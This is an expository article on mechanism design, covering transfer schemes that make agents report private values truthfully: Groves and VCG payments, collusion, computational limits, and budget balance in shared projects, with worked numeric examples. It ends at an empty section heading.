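# Transfer payments that make agents report their private states truthfully

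## What a transfer scheme has to do, and who can see what

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies rules for joint decisions when the people involved know things that the rule-maker does not. A city deciding whether to build a bridge needs to know what the bridge is worth to its residents, but they may have reason not to say because they will share the bill. The theory's main remedy is for the rule-maker to pay or charge each party so that each does best by reporting honestly.

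In 1954 Paul Samuelson argued that nobody would honestly reveal what a public good such as clean air is worth to them, because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), economists generally shared that view until Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 found payments that make the truth each person's best report. Leonid Hurwicz formalized the incentive to be honest as incentive compatibility in 1972, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the Academy's account for the general public, gives everyday examples of the incentive to misreport, such as insurers who claim high costs to justify a high price and well-insured workers who claim to be ill.

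### The model and the order of events

A group has *n* agents, each of which may be a person, a firm or a device. Agent *i* knows its own private state θᵢ (economists usually say "type"): what a task costs it, how badly it needs something, how reliable it is, where it is. A planner collects reports of these states. From the reports the planner chooses an allocation *x*, which settles who gets what or who does what, and a transfer tᵢ for each agent, positive if the agent receives money and negative if it pays. The agent's utility is

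uᵢ = vᵢ(x, θᵢ) + tᵢ

where vᵢ is the value of the allocation to an agent in that state, in money, less any cost the agent bears. Welfare is the sum of all the vᵢ. Transfers stay out of it, because a euro that moves from one agent to another changes who is better off and leaves the total alone. The planner wants the allocation with the highest welfare, and cannot find it without the states.

This formula assumes that a euro is worth the same to every agent, rich or poor, and that agents are risk neutral, so that an even chance of 2 euros or nothing is as good as 1 euro for certain. Both assumptions can fail. Nisan points out in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that people often prefer a smaller sure gain, and that auctions which raise equal revenue from risk-neutral bidders can then raise different amounts. Truthful reporting is much harder to achieve without money.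 Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a group chooses among three or more options and its members may rank them in any order, the only rule that never rewards a false ranking is one under which a single member always gets their way.

The planner announces the rule in advance and sticks to it, which is a third assumption. Events then run in this order:

1. Each agent learns its private state.
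2. Each agent sends the planner a report, true or false.
3. The planner chooses the allocation from the reports.
4. The agents act: they do the work or use the resource, with more or less care.
5. A monitor, meaning a trusted person or device, observes some of what they did or what came of it.
6. The planner makes the payments.

Many schemes have no action or monitor, so payment depends only on reports. *The Revelation Principle and Moral Hazard with Hidden Knowledge* (Rasmusen, 1999) describes a game with both, in which a worker learns the state, chooses an effort level and sends a message, and the wage depends on the message and the output. Such a payment is outcome-contingent, and contractors who may fail at a task will need one.

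### One machine, two users

Two research groups want the same machine on the same day. It is worth 80 to group A and 50 to group B, and only the groups know these values. Suppose the planner gives the machine for free to the group that reports the higher value. A higher report can only help a group, so both exaggerate. If the form allows reports up to 100, both write 100, the planner tosses a coin, and expected welfare is 65 instead of the 80 it would be if group A got the machine.

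Charging the winner its own claim gives each group a reason to understate what the machine is worth to it. If the machine is worth 80 to A, and A claims 80, wins and pays 80, it gains nothing. A will therefore claim less, by an amount that depends on its guess about B's claim. If A guesses too low and claims 45 while B claims 48, the machine goes to the wrong group.

It is easy to get honest reports, but harder to get them and also use them to pick the best allocation. For example, the planner could offer the machine to A at a fixed fee of 60 and give it to B if A declines. Neither group can gain by misreporting, since A's report only decides whether A buys at 60, and B's report decides nothing. But the planner ignores B's need, so A gets the machine even when it is worth 70 to A and 90 to B. Groves transfers produce both honest reports and the best allocation for a firm dividing machines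 among its divisions.

### Three senses of "incentive compatible"

Under an incentive compatible scheme no agent gains by misreporting. The phrase is incomplete until one adds what the agent is supposed to know or believe about the others. Write Uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ; θ) for agent *i*'s utility when it reports rᵢ, the others report r₋ᵢ and the true states are θ. The three standard conditions, each for every possible misreport rᵢ, are:

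- Dominant-strategy: Uᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ; θ) ≥ Uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ; θ), whatever the others report and whatever the states are.
- Ex post: Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θ) ≥ Uᵢ(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θ), whatever the states are, provided the others report truthfully.
- Bayesian: E[Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θ)] ≥ E[Uᵢ(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θ)], where E is the average over the others' states, given the agent's own, again provided the others report truthfully.

The fixed fee of 60 is incentive compatible in the dominant-strategy sense, because A has no reason to care what B writes.

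To illustrate the Bayesian sense, suppose each group's need is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, independently of the other's. The higher claim wins, and the winner pays half of its own claim. A group with a need of 80 that claims 80 wins with probability 0.8 and gains 40 when it wins, so its average gain is 32. If it claims 60, it wins with probability 0.6 and gains 50, an average of 30. If it claims 100, it always wins but gains only 30. So honesty is best on average, as long as the other group is honest. It would no longer be best if the group learned that its rival had claimed 40, because it could then claim 41 and pay 20.5 instead of 40.

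The ex post sense rules out that kind of regret, since an agent who learned everyone's true state would still be content to have told the truth. It differs from dominance only when one agent's value depends on what another knows. *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) gives the example of a public good whose worth to each agent is its own state plus a fraction γ of the others' states. For any such γ, the paper's transfers make truth the best reply to truth. But if the others understate their states, an agent does best to overstate its own. With two agents and γ = 0.5, an agent who expects the other to understate by 0.2 should overstate by 0.1, to offset the planner's mistake about the total. At γ = 0 this incentive disappears, and the ex post and dominant-strategy senses coincide.

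Dominant-strategy truthfulness implies ex post truthfulness, which implies Bayesian truthfulness, so the Bayesian condition is the easiest to meet. Unlike the other two, it relies on the planner knowing what agents believe. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris asked when a planner who wants honesty under every possible set of beliefs needs the ex post condition. With money and no limits on transfers, the two requirements are equivalent, but they may not be when transfers have to balance.

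### Staying in, and where the money comes from

A participation constraint requires that no agent do worse by joining the scheme than by staying out. A buyer who values an object at 20 will not accept a scheme that makes them pay 25.

Whether an agent will accept a scheme depends partly on whether it already knows its state. In Rasmusen's game, the worker accepts the contract before learning the state, so it only needs to expect a gain on average across states. An agent who already knows its state needs to expect a gain in that state. Nisan uses the strictest condition, under which no agent ends up worse off, whatever the others' states are.

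*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example in which this constraint prevents some worthwhile trades. An object is worth 0 or 80 to its seller and 100 or 20 to a possible buyer. Each value is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. Suppose a mediator arranges every worthwhile trade at the midpoint of the reported values. A seller with value 0 then expects 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming 80, so it lies. The mediator can make lying less rewarding by changing the prices and sometimes blocking a worthwhile trade. If the reported values are 0 and 100, the two sides still trade at 50. If they are 0 and 20, the price is 20, and if they are 80 and 100, it is 80, but in both cases the trade happens with probability only 5/6. A seller with value 0 now expects 33.33 whether it lies or not. Overall, a worthwhile trade falls through with probability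 1/12.

The margin cannot exceed 20 because a reluctant buyer will not pay more than the object is worth to it. By Myerson's inequality, a margin of 25 would let every worthwhile trade go ahead, so a planner who could force the reluctant buyer to accept a loss of 5 would lose none of those trades.

Budget balance requires that the transfers add up to zero. Myerson's sale meets this requirement automatically, since the seller receives what the buyer pays. Other schemes may need a subsidy or leave a surplus. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that sharing out a surplus destroys the incentive to be truthful, while throwing it away is a waste. In the example of the two research groups, if A buys the machine at the fixed fee of 60, the planner can safely pass the 60 to B, because nothing B reports can change it. But if B's claim set the price that A pays, giving B a share of the payment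 would give it a reason to raise its claim.

### Hidden information, hidden action and the monitor

Besides lacking agents' private information, a planner may be unable to see what they do, such as whether a contractor took care or a team member worked. Economists call the problem caused by hidden information adverse selection and the problem caused by hidden action moral hazard. When both are present, Myerson describes the planner's task as making it rational for everyone to be honest and obedient, that is, to report truthfully and then do what the planner recommends.

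An agent can also break both requirements at once. A contractor who overstates its skill may then choose a level of effort that suits the lie, so a scheme that deters each violation on its own can still fail. *Who and How?* (Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2025) specifies what the agent should do after a misreport as well as after the truth, and uses this to give a complete description of the incentive compatible schemes in its setting.

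How much a planner can do about any of this depends on the monitor.

| What the monitor sees | What payments can depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reports only | Two groups claim a machine, and nobody checks afterwards what it was worth to them |
| The joint result | Reports and one shared outcome | A project succeeds or fails, and nobody knows who was responsible |
| Each agent's contribution | Reports and that agent's own output or action | A meter records each household's electricity use |
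| The states themselves | Reports and the truth | An audit shows what a job really cost the firm |

A planner with no monitor can still elicit hidden information, as the machine example shows, but cannot influence a hidden action that leaves no trace. Observing a joint result gives the planner some influence, though a member of a large team may reckon that its own slacking barely shows in that result. A planner who sees the states can fine any gap between report and fact, but in practice audits come late, and an agent may be unable to pay the fine. The regulation literature that the Academy surveys covers both audits of firms' costs after the event and collusion between a firm and its auditor, so the monitor's trustworthiness is also an assumption.

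### Why it is enough to study honest reporting

Real institutions seldom ask people to state their private information outright. They use auctions, haggling and application forms, and people respond by bluffing. The revelation principle lets a theorist set this variety aside. In an equilibrium, each agent's behaviour is its best reply to the others'. The principle holds that if agents reach an outcome in equilibrium under some scheme, a planner can reach the same outcome with a scheme that asks for private states directly and makes honesty an equilibrium.

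The proof starts with any scheme and an equilibrium of it, in which an agent with state θ sends some message m(θ). In a new scheme, agents report their states, and the planner converts each reported state into the message m assigns to it, then applies the old rule. An agent who reports a false state θ′ gets what it would have got by sending m(θ′) in the old scheme. Since that was no better for it than sending m(θ), it has no reason to lie.

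Nisan analyses an auction in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays their own bid, with each bidder's value equally likely to be anywhere in a fixed range, and finds that bidding half one's value is the best reply to a rival who does the same. In the truthful version of this auction, a planner asks the bidders for their values and halves them on the bidders' behalf, which is the half-claim rule for the machine.

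The principle is mostly useful for proving that something cannot be done, because if no honest scheme achieves an allocation, no scheme does. For example, the buyer and seller of a piano might each name a price and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller asks too much, the buyer offers too little, and in the best equilibrium they trade only if the buyer's value is higher by at least a quarter. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983, by searching only the honest schemes, that no voluntary scheme without outside money achieves larger expected gains in this case.

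The revelation principle guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others. The piano rule has infinitely many, some with no trade at all. The principle also assumes that agents can describe their states in full, though Nisan notes that schemes with several rounds may need far less communication. Finally, it assumes a single planner. When several planners compete for the same agent, what the agent wants from one depends on what the others have offered, and the simple version of the principle fails.

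The mediator also has to keep reports confidential. In Myerson's repaired sale, an eager seller who learned before reporting that the buyer was eager would expect 66.67 from lying and 50 from reporting honestly.

Finally, the planner must keep its promises. The economists Doval and Skreta observe that work on schemes that run over time normally assumes the planner can commit to long-term contracts, often for technical convenience. They add that this assumption lets the revelation principle simplify the planner's problem. Without commitment, a planner who learns in January that the machine is worth 80 to group A can raise A's fee in February. A group that expects this will understate its need in January, even if January's payments are well designed.

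## A firm dividing machines among its divisions

A company's head office often owns something that several divisions want, such as machines or capital, but only the division managers know what they could earn with it. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) worked out how to pay the managers so that they report honestly. He traced the problem to an old debate about planned economies. A central bureau that gives factories detailed orders needs accurate reports from them, while a bureau that leaves decisions to the factories has to give their managers a reason to decide well. Groves argued that any large organisation faces the same problem.

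His model is a conglomerate with a head and several divisions. Each manager observes a private state, for example how productive an extra machine would be in that division. The managers exchange messages with the head but not with one another. Then the head allocates the resource, and each manager makes local decisions, such as how many people to hire. A division's profit depends on its own state, its manager's decisions and the head's allocation. The head wants to maximize total profit.

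Each division keeps its own profit, so a manager who cares about that profit may exaggerate to get more of the resource. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* criticizes much of the literature for giving managers no reason to lie. It argues that if managers don't care who gets what, headquarters can simply ask them what they know.

### Three ways to pay a manager

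The most familiar scheme pays managers like workers, with a fixed wage for making the right decision and nothing otherwise. This gives them the right incentives almost by definition, but the head has to know what every manager did and should have done, and with that knowledge would hardly need their reports.

Under profit sharing, each manager receives a salary plus a fixed share of the firm's total profit, so the head only has to observe the total. A manager who lies or decides badly lowers everyone's pay, including their own, but nobody can tell from the total who was responsible. This is a serious problem when everyone can observe only joint output.

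The scheme that Groves proposed, which he called "own profit", lets each division keep what it earns and adds a payment that the head computes from the messages. The head works out how much the other divisions can expect to earn, given the messages and assuming that everyone now makes the best decisions. The payment to manager *i* is

(expected profit of all the other divisions, given the messages) − Aᵢ

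where Aᵢ is a constant, which Groves compares to a franchise fee. A manager's own profit plus this payment comes to the firm's expected total profit, less the constant. The manager therefore wants the total to be as large as possible, both when sending a message and when making local decisions.

| Scheme | What the head must observe | Does a colleague's bad local decision lower a manager's pay? |
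|---|---|---|
| Paid worker | Every manager's decisions, and what the best decisions would have been | No |
| Profit sharing | The firm's total profit | Yes |
| Own profit | Only the messages, if each division keeps its own profit | No, though colleagues' messages affect it |

The ranking by information changes if all profits flow to the head instead of staying in the divisions. The head still needs to know only total profit for profit sharing, but must see each division's profit to use a scheme based on own profit.

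### Why the divisions' states must be independent

Groves assumes that one manager's state carries no information about another's. He explains that otherwise a manager could learn more about another division from a message the head passes on than the head learned from it.

His proof also needs the assumption that the states are independent because, without it, one division's report could change the head's estimate of another's profit. Suppose division B's message says only that it wants a machine, and its profit from one will be either 4 or 8. If A and B tend to do well at the same times, the head might expect B to earn 7 when A reports good conditions and 5 when A reports bad ones. A's payment includes B's expected profit, so A gains 2 by reporting good conditions, even if the report doesn't affect who gets a machine.

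The problem goes away if managers can describe their states in full, because the head can then compute B's profit from B's report alone. Full reports also strengthen the result. Groves's 1973 theorem establishes honesty only in the Bayesian sense and assumes that the other managers decide well. According to Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979), Groves and Martin Loeb showed in 1975 that with full communication the same payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Clarke had already proved this for agents whose state is a single number. *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) examines a headquarters that also coordinates prices, funds and research spending for its divisions.

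### The Groves transfer and the pivot charge

Suppose now that each agent reports its whole state. Write r for the list of reports and x*(r) for the allocation with the highest total reported value. The Groves transfer to agent *i* is

tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*(r), rⱼ) + hᵢ(r₋ᵢ)

The sum is the total value that all the agents except *i* report for the chosen allocation. The term hᵢ can be any function of the others' reports, but it must not depend on agent *i*'s own report.

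The pivot charge comes from one particular choice of hᵢ, which is to subtract the most that the others could have had without *i*. Agent *i* then pays

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x, rⱼ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*(r), rⱼ)

Each division pays a pivot charge equal to the loss that its presence causes the others. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism combines these charges with the welfare-maximising allocation. William Vickrey proposed charges of this kind for auctions in 1961.

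Suppose a head has two identical machines and three divisions, whose values for a first and a second machine are as follows.

| Division | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 1 |

If all three report truthfully, the head gives one machine to A and one to B, for a welfare of 16. Without A, it would be best to give one machine each to B and C, for a welfare of 7 + 5 = 12. With A, B and C together get 7, so A pays 12 − 7 = 5. Without B, A and C would get 9 + 5 = 14, and with B they get 9, so B also pays 5. C's presence doesn't change what the others get, so C pays nothing. After the charges, A gains 4 and B gains 2.

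Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes a shortcut for identical items. An agent who wins K items pays the sum of the K highest losing claims by other agents. C's claim of 5 is the highest losing claim here, so A and B each pay 5.

### Why truth is a dominant strategy

The proof works for any Groves transfer, and so for the pivot charge.

1. Fix the reports r₋ᵢ that the others send. They may be true or false.
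2. If agent *i*'s report leads the head to choose allocation x, the agent's utility is vᵢ(x, θᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x, rⱼ) + hᵢ(r₋ᵢ). The first term uses its true state θᵢ, because that determines what the allocation is really worth to it.
3. Agent *i* cannot influence hᵢ(r₋ᵢ), so it wants the allocation x that makes vᵢ(x, θᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x, rⱼ) as large as possible.
4. The head chooses the x that makes vᵢ(x, rᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x, rⱼ) as large as possible. If the agent reports rᵢ = θᵢ, this is exactly the sum in step 3, so the head picks the allocation that is best for the agent.
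5. Any other report leads to an allocation that was already available in step 4, so it cannot give the agent more.

Step 1 allowed any reports from the others, so an agent does best by reporting truthfully whatever they report. Under the pivot charge, a truthful agent also never loses by taking part. Its gain equals the highest reported total with the agent included minus the highest total without the agent, and the head can always match the latter by giving the agent nothing.

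False claims in the example illustrate this. If C claims 8 for its first machine, it displaces B and pays B's claim of 7 for a machine worth 5 to it, losing 2. If A claims that a second machine is worth 8 to it, it wins both and pays 7 + 5 = 12 for machines worth 13, so its gain falls from 4 to 1. B would gain nothing by claiming more, since its charge depends on C's claim, and would lose its machine by claiming less than 5.

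Profit sharing gives weaker protection. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* states that, for managers who do not mind effort, truth is a dominant strategy under the Groves scheme but only an equilibrium under profit sharing. Suppose C wrongly claims 10 for a first machine and 9.5 for a second. If A reports truthfully, C gets both machines, which are really worth a total of 6 to it. A manager of A who receives a share of the firm's actual profit does better by claiming 11, because A and C then get one machine each and the firm earns 14. Under the pivot charge, A would have to pay 9.5 for a machine worth 9 to it, so its manager would rather tell the truth.

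The same paper considers managers who dislike effort. Honesty is then generally not even an equilibrium under profit sharing. Without uncertainty, a reinterpreted Groves scheme still makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, and the head in effect counts the managers' effort as a cost to the firm.

Ausubel and Milgrom stress that dominance also gives managers no reason to spend time and money finding out what the other divisions need, because the information would not change their reports.

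Divisions can pay different prices for identical machines. If C had not wanted a machine, A would have paid 3 (B's claim for a second machine) and B would have paid 4 (A's claim for a second machine). A single price of 4 would look fairer, but A could lower it to 3 by hiding its interest in a second machine. When Groves rewrote his payments as prices for the resource, he also found that the prices generally differ between divisions, as do the rules for computing them. When all divisions are alike, the rule is the same for each and takes the form of a quantity discount.

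In the example the head collects 10, and someone has to decide what happens to that money. Without the hᵢ terms, the head would instead pay 7 to A, 9 to B and 16 to C, a total of 32.

### What managers can gain by colluding

The proof in the previous section considers one agent at a time, but two agents can sometimes gain by coordinating their reports. If C reports that it has no use for a machine, A and B still win, but A pays 3 instead of 5 and B pays 4 instead of 5. C wins no machine either way, so B can pay C half a unit to make this false report, and both come out ahead. A saves 2 without paying C. The machines still go where they are worth most, but the head collects 7 instead of 10.

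Collusion can also spoil the allocation. *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) gives the example of a project worth −3 to one person and +1 each to two others. The total is −1, so the project is rejected if everyone reports truthfully. If the two supporters each claim +3, it goes ahead and nobody pays anything. But the supporters risk misjudging the opponent's report. If the opponent reported −5, the project would still go ahead, and each supporter would pay 2 for something worth 1.

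Green and Laffont prove that no scheme, whatever its hᵢ, can always pick the best allocation, make truth a dominant strategy for individuals, and also be proof against coalitions of two, or of any other fixed size. If the head knows who is colluding, it can treat the coalition as one agent. If B and C were merged, they would honestly report values of 7, 5, 3 and 1, win one machine and pay 4, while A would pay 5.

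They also find that the danger shrinks in large groups, where a small coalition is unlikely to change the outcome. Assuming normally distributed values, they show that the chance that any coalition smaller than roughly the square root of the population can gain more than a given amount per member goes to zero as the population grows. This result is more useful to a government polling a city about a park than to a firm with three divisions.

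*Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about VCG auctions. In its model, colluders never win more items than they would have won by bidding honestly, and collusion raises neither welfare nor revenue. If bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, adding one honest bidder for each colluder makes up for the lost welfare, so the loss is large only when the coalition is large.

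Whether colluders can win extra items depends on what agents want. Ausubel and Milgrom describe an auction of two licences in which one bidder wants only the pair, for 2 billion dollars, and two others each want one licence, worth half a billion to them. The pair should go to the first bidder. But if the other two each bid 2 billion, they win one licence each and pay nothing, because, given the other's bid, neither causes any loss to the rest. A single bidder could do the same under two names, though a head office knows how many divisions it has. Ausubel and Milgrom show that losing bidders cannot gain this way when every bidder regards the items as substitutes, as the three divisions do because each extra machine is worth less to them than the one before.

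The same authors think low revenue is the main reason sellers rarely use VCG. If the two smaller bidders really valued a licence at 2 billion each, they would win by bidding truthfully and still pay nothing. A firm dividing its machines has less reason to mind low revenue, since it cares more about putting the machines in the right place than about collecting money from the divisions.

### Why only Groves transfers will do

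In most settings, no other scheme gets truthful reports and allocates machines just as efficiently, so a head who dislikes these side effects cannot avoid them by switching schemes. To see why, suppose division A wants only one machine, while B and C report the values in the table. The best allocation gives A a machine only if A values it above 5.

All reports that win A a machine must cost it the same amount, p, or A would always send the cheapest. Likewise, all reports that lose must cost it the same amount, q. A prefers winning when its value is more than p − q. It must prefer winning at any value above 5 and losing at any value below 5, so p − q must be 5. The head can choose q, but only as a function of B's and C's reports, which makes the payment a Groves transfer. If losers pay nothing, q is 0 and A pays the pivot charge.

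The argument requires that A's possible values include some arbitrarily close to 5 on both sides. If the head knows that A's value is either 4 or 9, any payment difference from 4 to 9 keeps A honest. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives an auction in which this matters a great deal. The auctioneer knows that a bidder wants exactly one of two items and values it at 4 dollars or more, but does not know which item. VCG charges the bidder 1 dollar, while a flat price of 4 dollars also keeps the bidder honest and is just as efficient.

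Green and Laffont had proved the general result in 1977 for agents who may have any values, or any continuous values. Holmström extended it to every smoothly connected set of possible values, meaning that any value function in the set can be changed gradually into any other without leaving the set. This includes every convex set, so assuming, for example, that each division's value rises more slowly with each extra unit does not make other transfers possible. Holmström considered this bad news because Groves transfers do not generally add up to zero. The planner can get around this by requiring honesty only in the Bayesian sense, which allows more kinds of payment.

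The head might instead choose not to maximise total value, for example to favour a struggling division. A theorem of Kevin Roberts, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarises, limits the alternatives. If there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may value them in any way, payments can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy only for rules that maximise a weighted sum of the agents' values plus a fixed bonus for each outcome. The head can count the struggling division's values double or give a bonus to some allocations, but can do little else. Divisions that care only about their own machines do not satisfy the theorem's conditions, but later work extended it to some restricted cases, including auctions of packages of goods.

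### When the best allocation is too hard to find

With three divisions, the head can easily find the best allocation by picking the two highest claims. The problem becomes much harder when divisions want particular combinations of many different machines. It is then NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no method solves every case in polynomial time. A head with a deadline may use a rule of thumb that usually comes close to the best allocation. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) shows that using such a rule generally destroys the incentive to be honest.

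Suppose a packaging division needs two machines for a production line. The pair is worth 10 to it, and one machine alone is worth nothing. A printing division needs one machine, worth 7, and a labelling division needs one, worth 6. The best allocation gives one machine each to printing and labelling, for a total value of 13. The head uses the simple rule of meeting the largest claim first, so packaging gets both machines and the total is 10. The head then computes the pivot charges with the same rule.

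If the printing manager is honest, the division gets nothing and pays nothing. If the manager claims 11, the head gives printing a machine, can no longer satisfy packaging, and gives the other machine to labelling. Without printing, the rule would have given the other divisions a value of 10, and now they get 6, so printing pays 4 for a machine worth 7 and gains 3 by lying.

Step 4 of the proof fails because the head no longer chooses the allocation with the highest reported total. The manager still wants to maximize that total, counting printing at its true value, and can gain by lying to correct the head's mistake. Here the lie raises the firm's profit from 10 to 13. But the manager has to guess the other reports correctly. If labelling had needed no machine, claiming 11 would have cost printing 10 for a machine worth 7, and the firm would have earned 7 instead of 10.

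Nisan and Ronen use a starker example, in which a faulty auction gives an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values the item at 2 million dollars, Bob at 1.7 million and Carol at 1 million. Alice gains by bidding below Bob, and Bob then gains by bidding below Alice, so it is hard to say who will get the item.

They prove that this happens with almost any shortcut. In an auction of combinations of goods, Groves payments keep bidders honest only if the rule finds the best allocation within some fixed list of allocations (their proof leaves out a negligible set of cases with ties). For example, the head could consider only allocations that give all the machines to one division. With the values in the first table, A would get both machines, for a welfare of 13 instead of 16, and every division would report honestly. But unless such a rule always finds the true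 optimum, in some cases the only agent who wants an item does not get it. For a class of cost-minimisation problems, such as choosing the cheapest route through a network whose links have different owners, a truthful rule with Groves payments that does not always find the optimum can lead to costs arbitrarily far above the minimum.

Nisan and Ronen's own remedy lets agents help the head openly. Along with its true values, each agent may submit an appeal, which proposes a different set of reports for the rule to try. The printing manager could report 7 and ask the head to see what the rule would do if the claim were 11. The head compares the two allocations using the original reports and chooses the one worth 13 over the one worth 10. Truth is still not a dominant strategy in the strict sense, since an agent might know of a useful lie and fail to include it in the appeal. Nisan and Ronen argue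 that such an agent does better to put the lie in the appeal, where the head can check whether it helps.

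## A shared project that must pay for itself

When a head office collects pivot charges from its divisions, the money stays in the firm. Neighbours who want to build something together have no head office, so they lose whatever they pay in charges and have nobody to ask if the scheme needs a subsidy.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora are voting on a shared well that costs 90. If they build it, each pays 30. The well is worth 50 to Ana, 40 to Ben and 5 to Cora.

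| Member | Value | Value minus share of cost | Pivot charge | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Ben | 40 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Cora | 5 | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 20 | −15 |

The values add up to 95, so building raises welfare by 5. Without Ana, Ben and Cora would not build, because they would lose 15 between them, so Ana pays 15. Without Ben, Ana and Cora would not build, because they would lose 5 between them, so Ben pays 5. Without Cora, Ana and Ben would still build, so Cora pays nothing.

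The group makes the right decision and still ends up 15 worse off than if nobody had suggested a well, because it pays out 20 to secure a gain of 5. Cora's loss of 25 is a separate problem. She could stop the project only by claiming that the well would harm her, which would incur a charge of 30. The scheme therefore fails the participation constraint and works only if someone can compel Cora to take part, as a town does when it taxes its residents.

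### Why the planner cannot hand the money back

Returning the 20 in equal shares of 6.67 is the obvious remedy, but it gives Cora a reason to understate what the well is worth to her. If she claims 1 instead of 5, the group still builds the well, Ana's charge rises to 19 and Ben's to 9, and Cora's refund rises to 9.33. Ana can also gain by understating her value. If she claims 46, Ben's charge rises from 5 to 9 and her refund from 6.67 to 8. Each lie benefits the person who tells it if the other members are honest. If Ana and Cora both tell these lies, the claims add up to 87 and the well isn't built.

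Cleverer refunds cannot solve the problem completely. Take two members, each of whom may gain or lose any amount up to 10 from a project after paying their share. Write a and b for their net values and W(a, b) for the best achievable welfare, which is a + b if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Under any Groves transfers, the payments to the two members add up to W(a, b) + h₁(b) + h₂(a). For the budget to balance, W must therefore split into a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b. It would follow that

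W(10, 10) + W(−10, −10) = W(10, −10) + W(−10, 10)

because both sides contain the same four parts. But the left side is 20 and the right side is 0. Since only Groves transfers make truth a dominant strategy while always choosing the best allocation, no scheme does both and balances its budget. Green and Laffont proved this for public projects, and *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008) applies it to votes with equal cost shares like this one. There are exceptions elsewhere, including some auctions of several objects that *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) identifies.

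A group that insists on a balanced budget and dominant strategies will sometimes make bad decisions. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) proves that, unless such a scheme uses chance, it must ignore the values of one member, the "sink", who receives whatever the others pay. If Cora is the sink, Ana and Ben decide to build and neither owes anything. If Ana is the sink, only Ben's gain of 10 and Cora's loss of 25 count, so the group does not build. Cora pays Ana 10, and the group misses out on the net gain of 5.

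### How much of the money can go back

Cavallo, in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (2006), found a refund that is always safe. For each agent, the planner works out the smallest total that the pivot charges could come to, whatever that agent reported, and pays the agent 1/n of it:

refundᵢ = (1/n) × min over r′ᵢ of [total charges when *i* reports r′ᵢ and the others report r₋ᵢ]

An agent's own report cannot affect its refund. Each refund is at most 1/n of what the planner collects from the n agents, so the planner never runs a deficit.

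This works well when agents compete for one item. In Cavallo's example, four agents value an item at 10, 8, 5 and 4, so the winner pays 8. The first two agents each get back a quarter of 5, and the other two each get back a quarter of 8. The refunds total 6.5, or 81% of the payment. With n agents, the amount not refunded is always 2/n times the gap between the second and third highest values, which goes to zero as the group grows. No other scheme for a single item returns more if it treats agents alike, chooses the best allocation, makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, never runs a deficit and never leaves anyone worse off. Cavallo suggests using the rule to allocate time on a publicly owned supercomputer, where nobody wants to make a profit.

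In the vote on the well, however, the rule returns nothing, because any one member could have reported a value that made all the charges zero. Given Ana's and Ben's reports, Cora could have claimed that the well was worth 90 to her, and then nobody's presence would have changed the decision. Either Ana or Ben could have done the same by claiming that it was worth nothing. In *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012) proved that when members share the cost equally, any other Groves scheme that avoids a deficit must sometimes leave the group with less than VCG does. When the shares differ, some schemes do at least as well as VCG in every case and better in some.

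Other rules can still improve the worst case. *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*, by Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues, compares what members keep with the best possible total, counting the unspent 90 as theirs if they do not build. By this measure, VCG guarantees three members only a third of the best total. Its worst case is a project worth 90 to one member and nothing to the others, for which the charges come to 60. The paper's best rule for three members collects 30 in that case and guarantees two thirds, the highest share possible. With Ana, Ben and Cora, though, it collects 23.3, more than VCG's 20.

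Naroditskiy and colleagues conjectured that the guaranteed share approaches 100% as the group grows, and Guo (2026) proved it in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*. The ideal refund would depend on how far the members' total value falls short of the cost, but the planner cannot use a member's own report to calculate that member's refund. Guo's scheme instead estimates the refund by replacing the member's report with one drawn from the other members and averaging over all possible draws. The error in this estimate is a known function of the total, so the planner can estimate the error in the same way, then the error in that estimate, and so on. A small extra charge then covers any deficit.

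The guarantee improves very slowly as membership grows. The lost share shrinks in proportion to 1/log log n, and log log n is about 2.6 for a million members and 3.0 for a billion. Guo's result therefore settles what is possible in principle but guarantees little for an actual town. It also omits the participation constraint, so someone in Cora's position can still end up worse off.

### Paying for the expected effect on others

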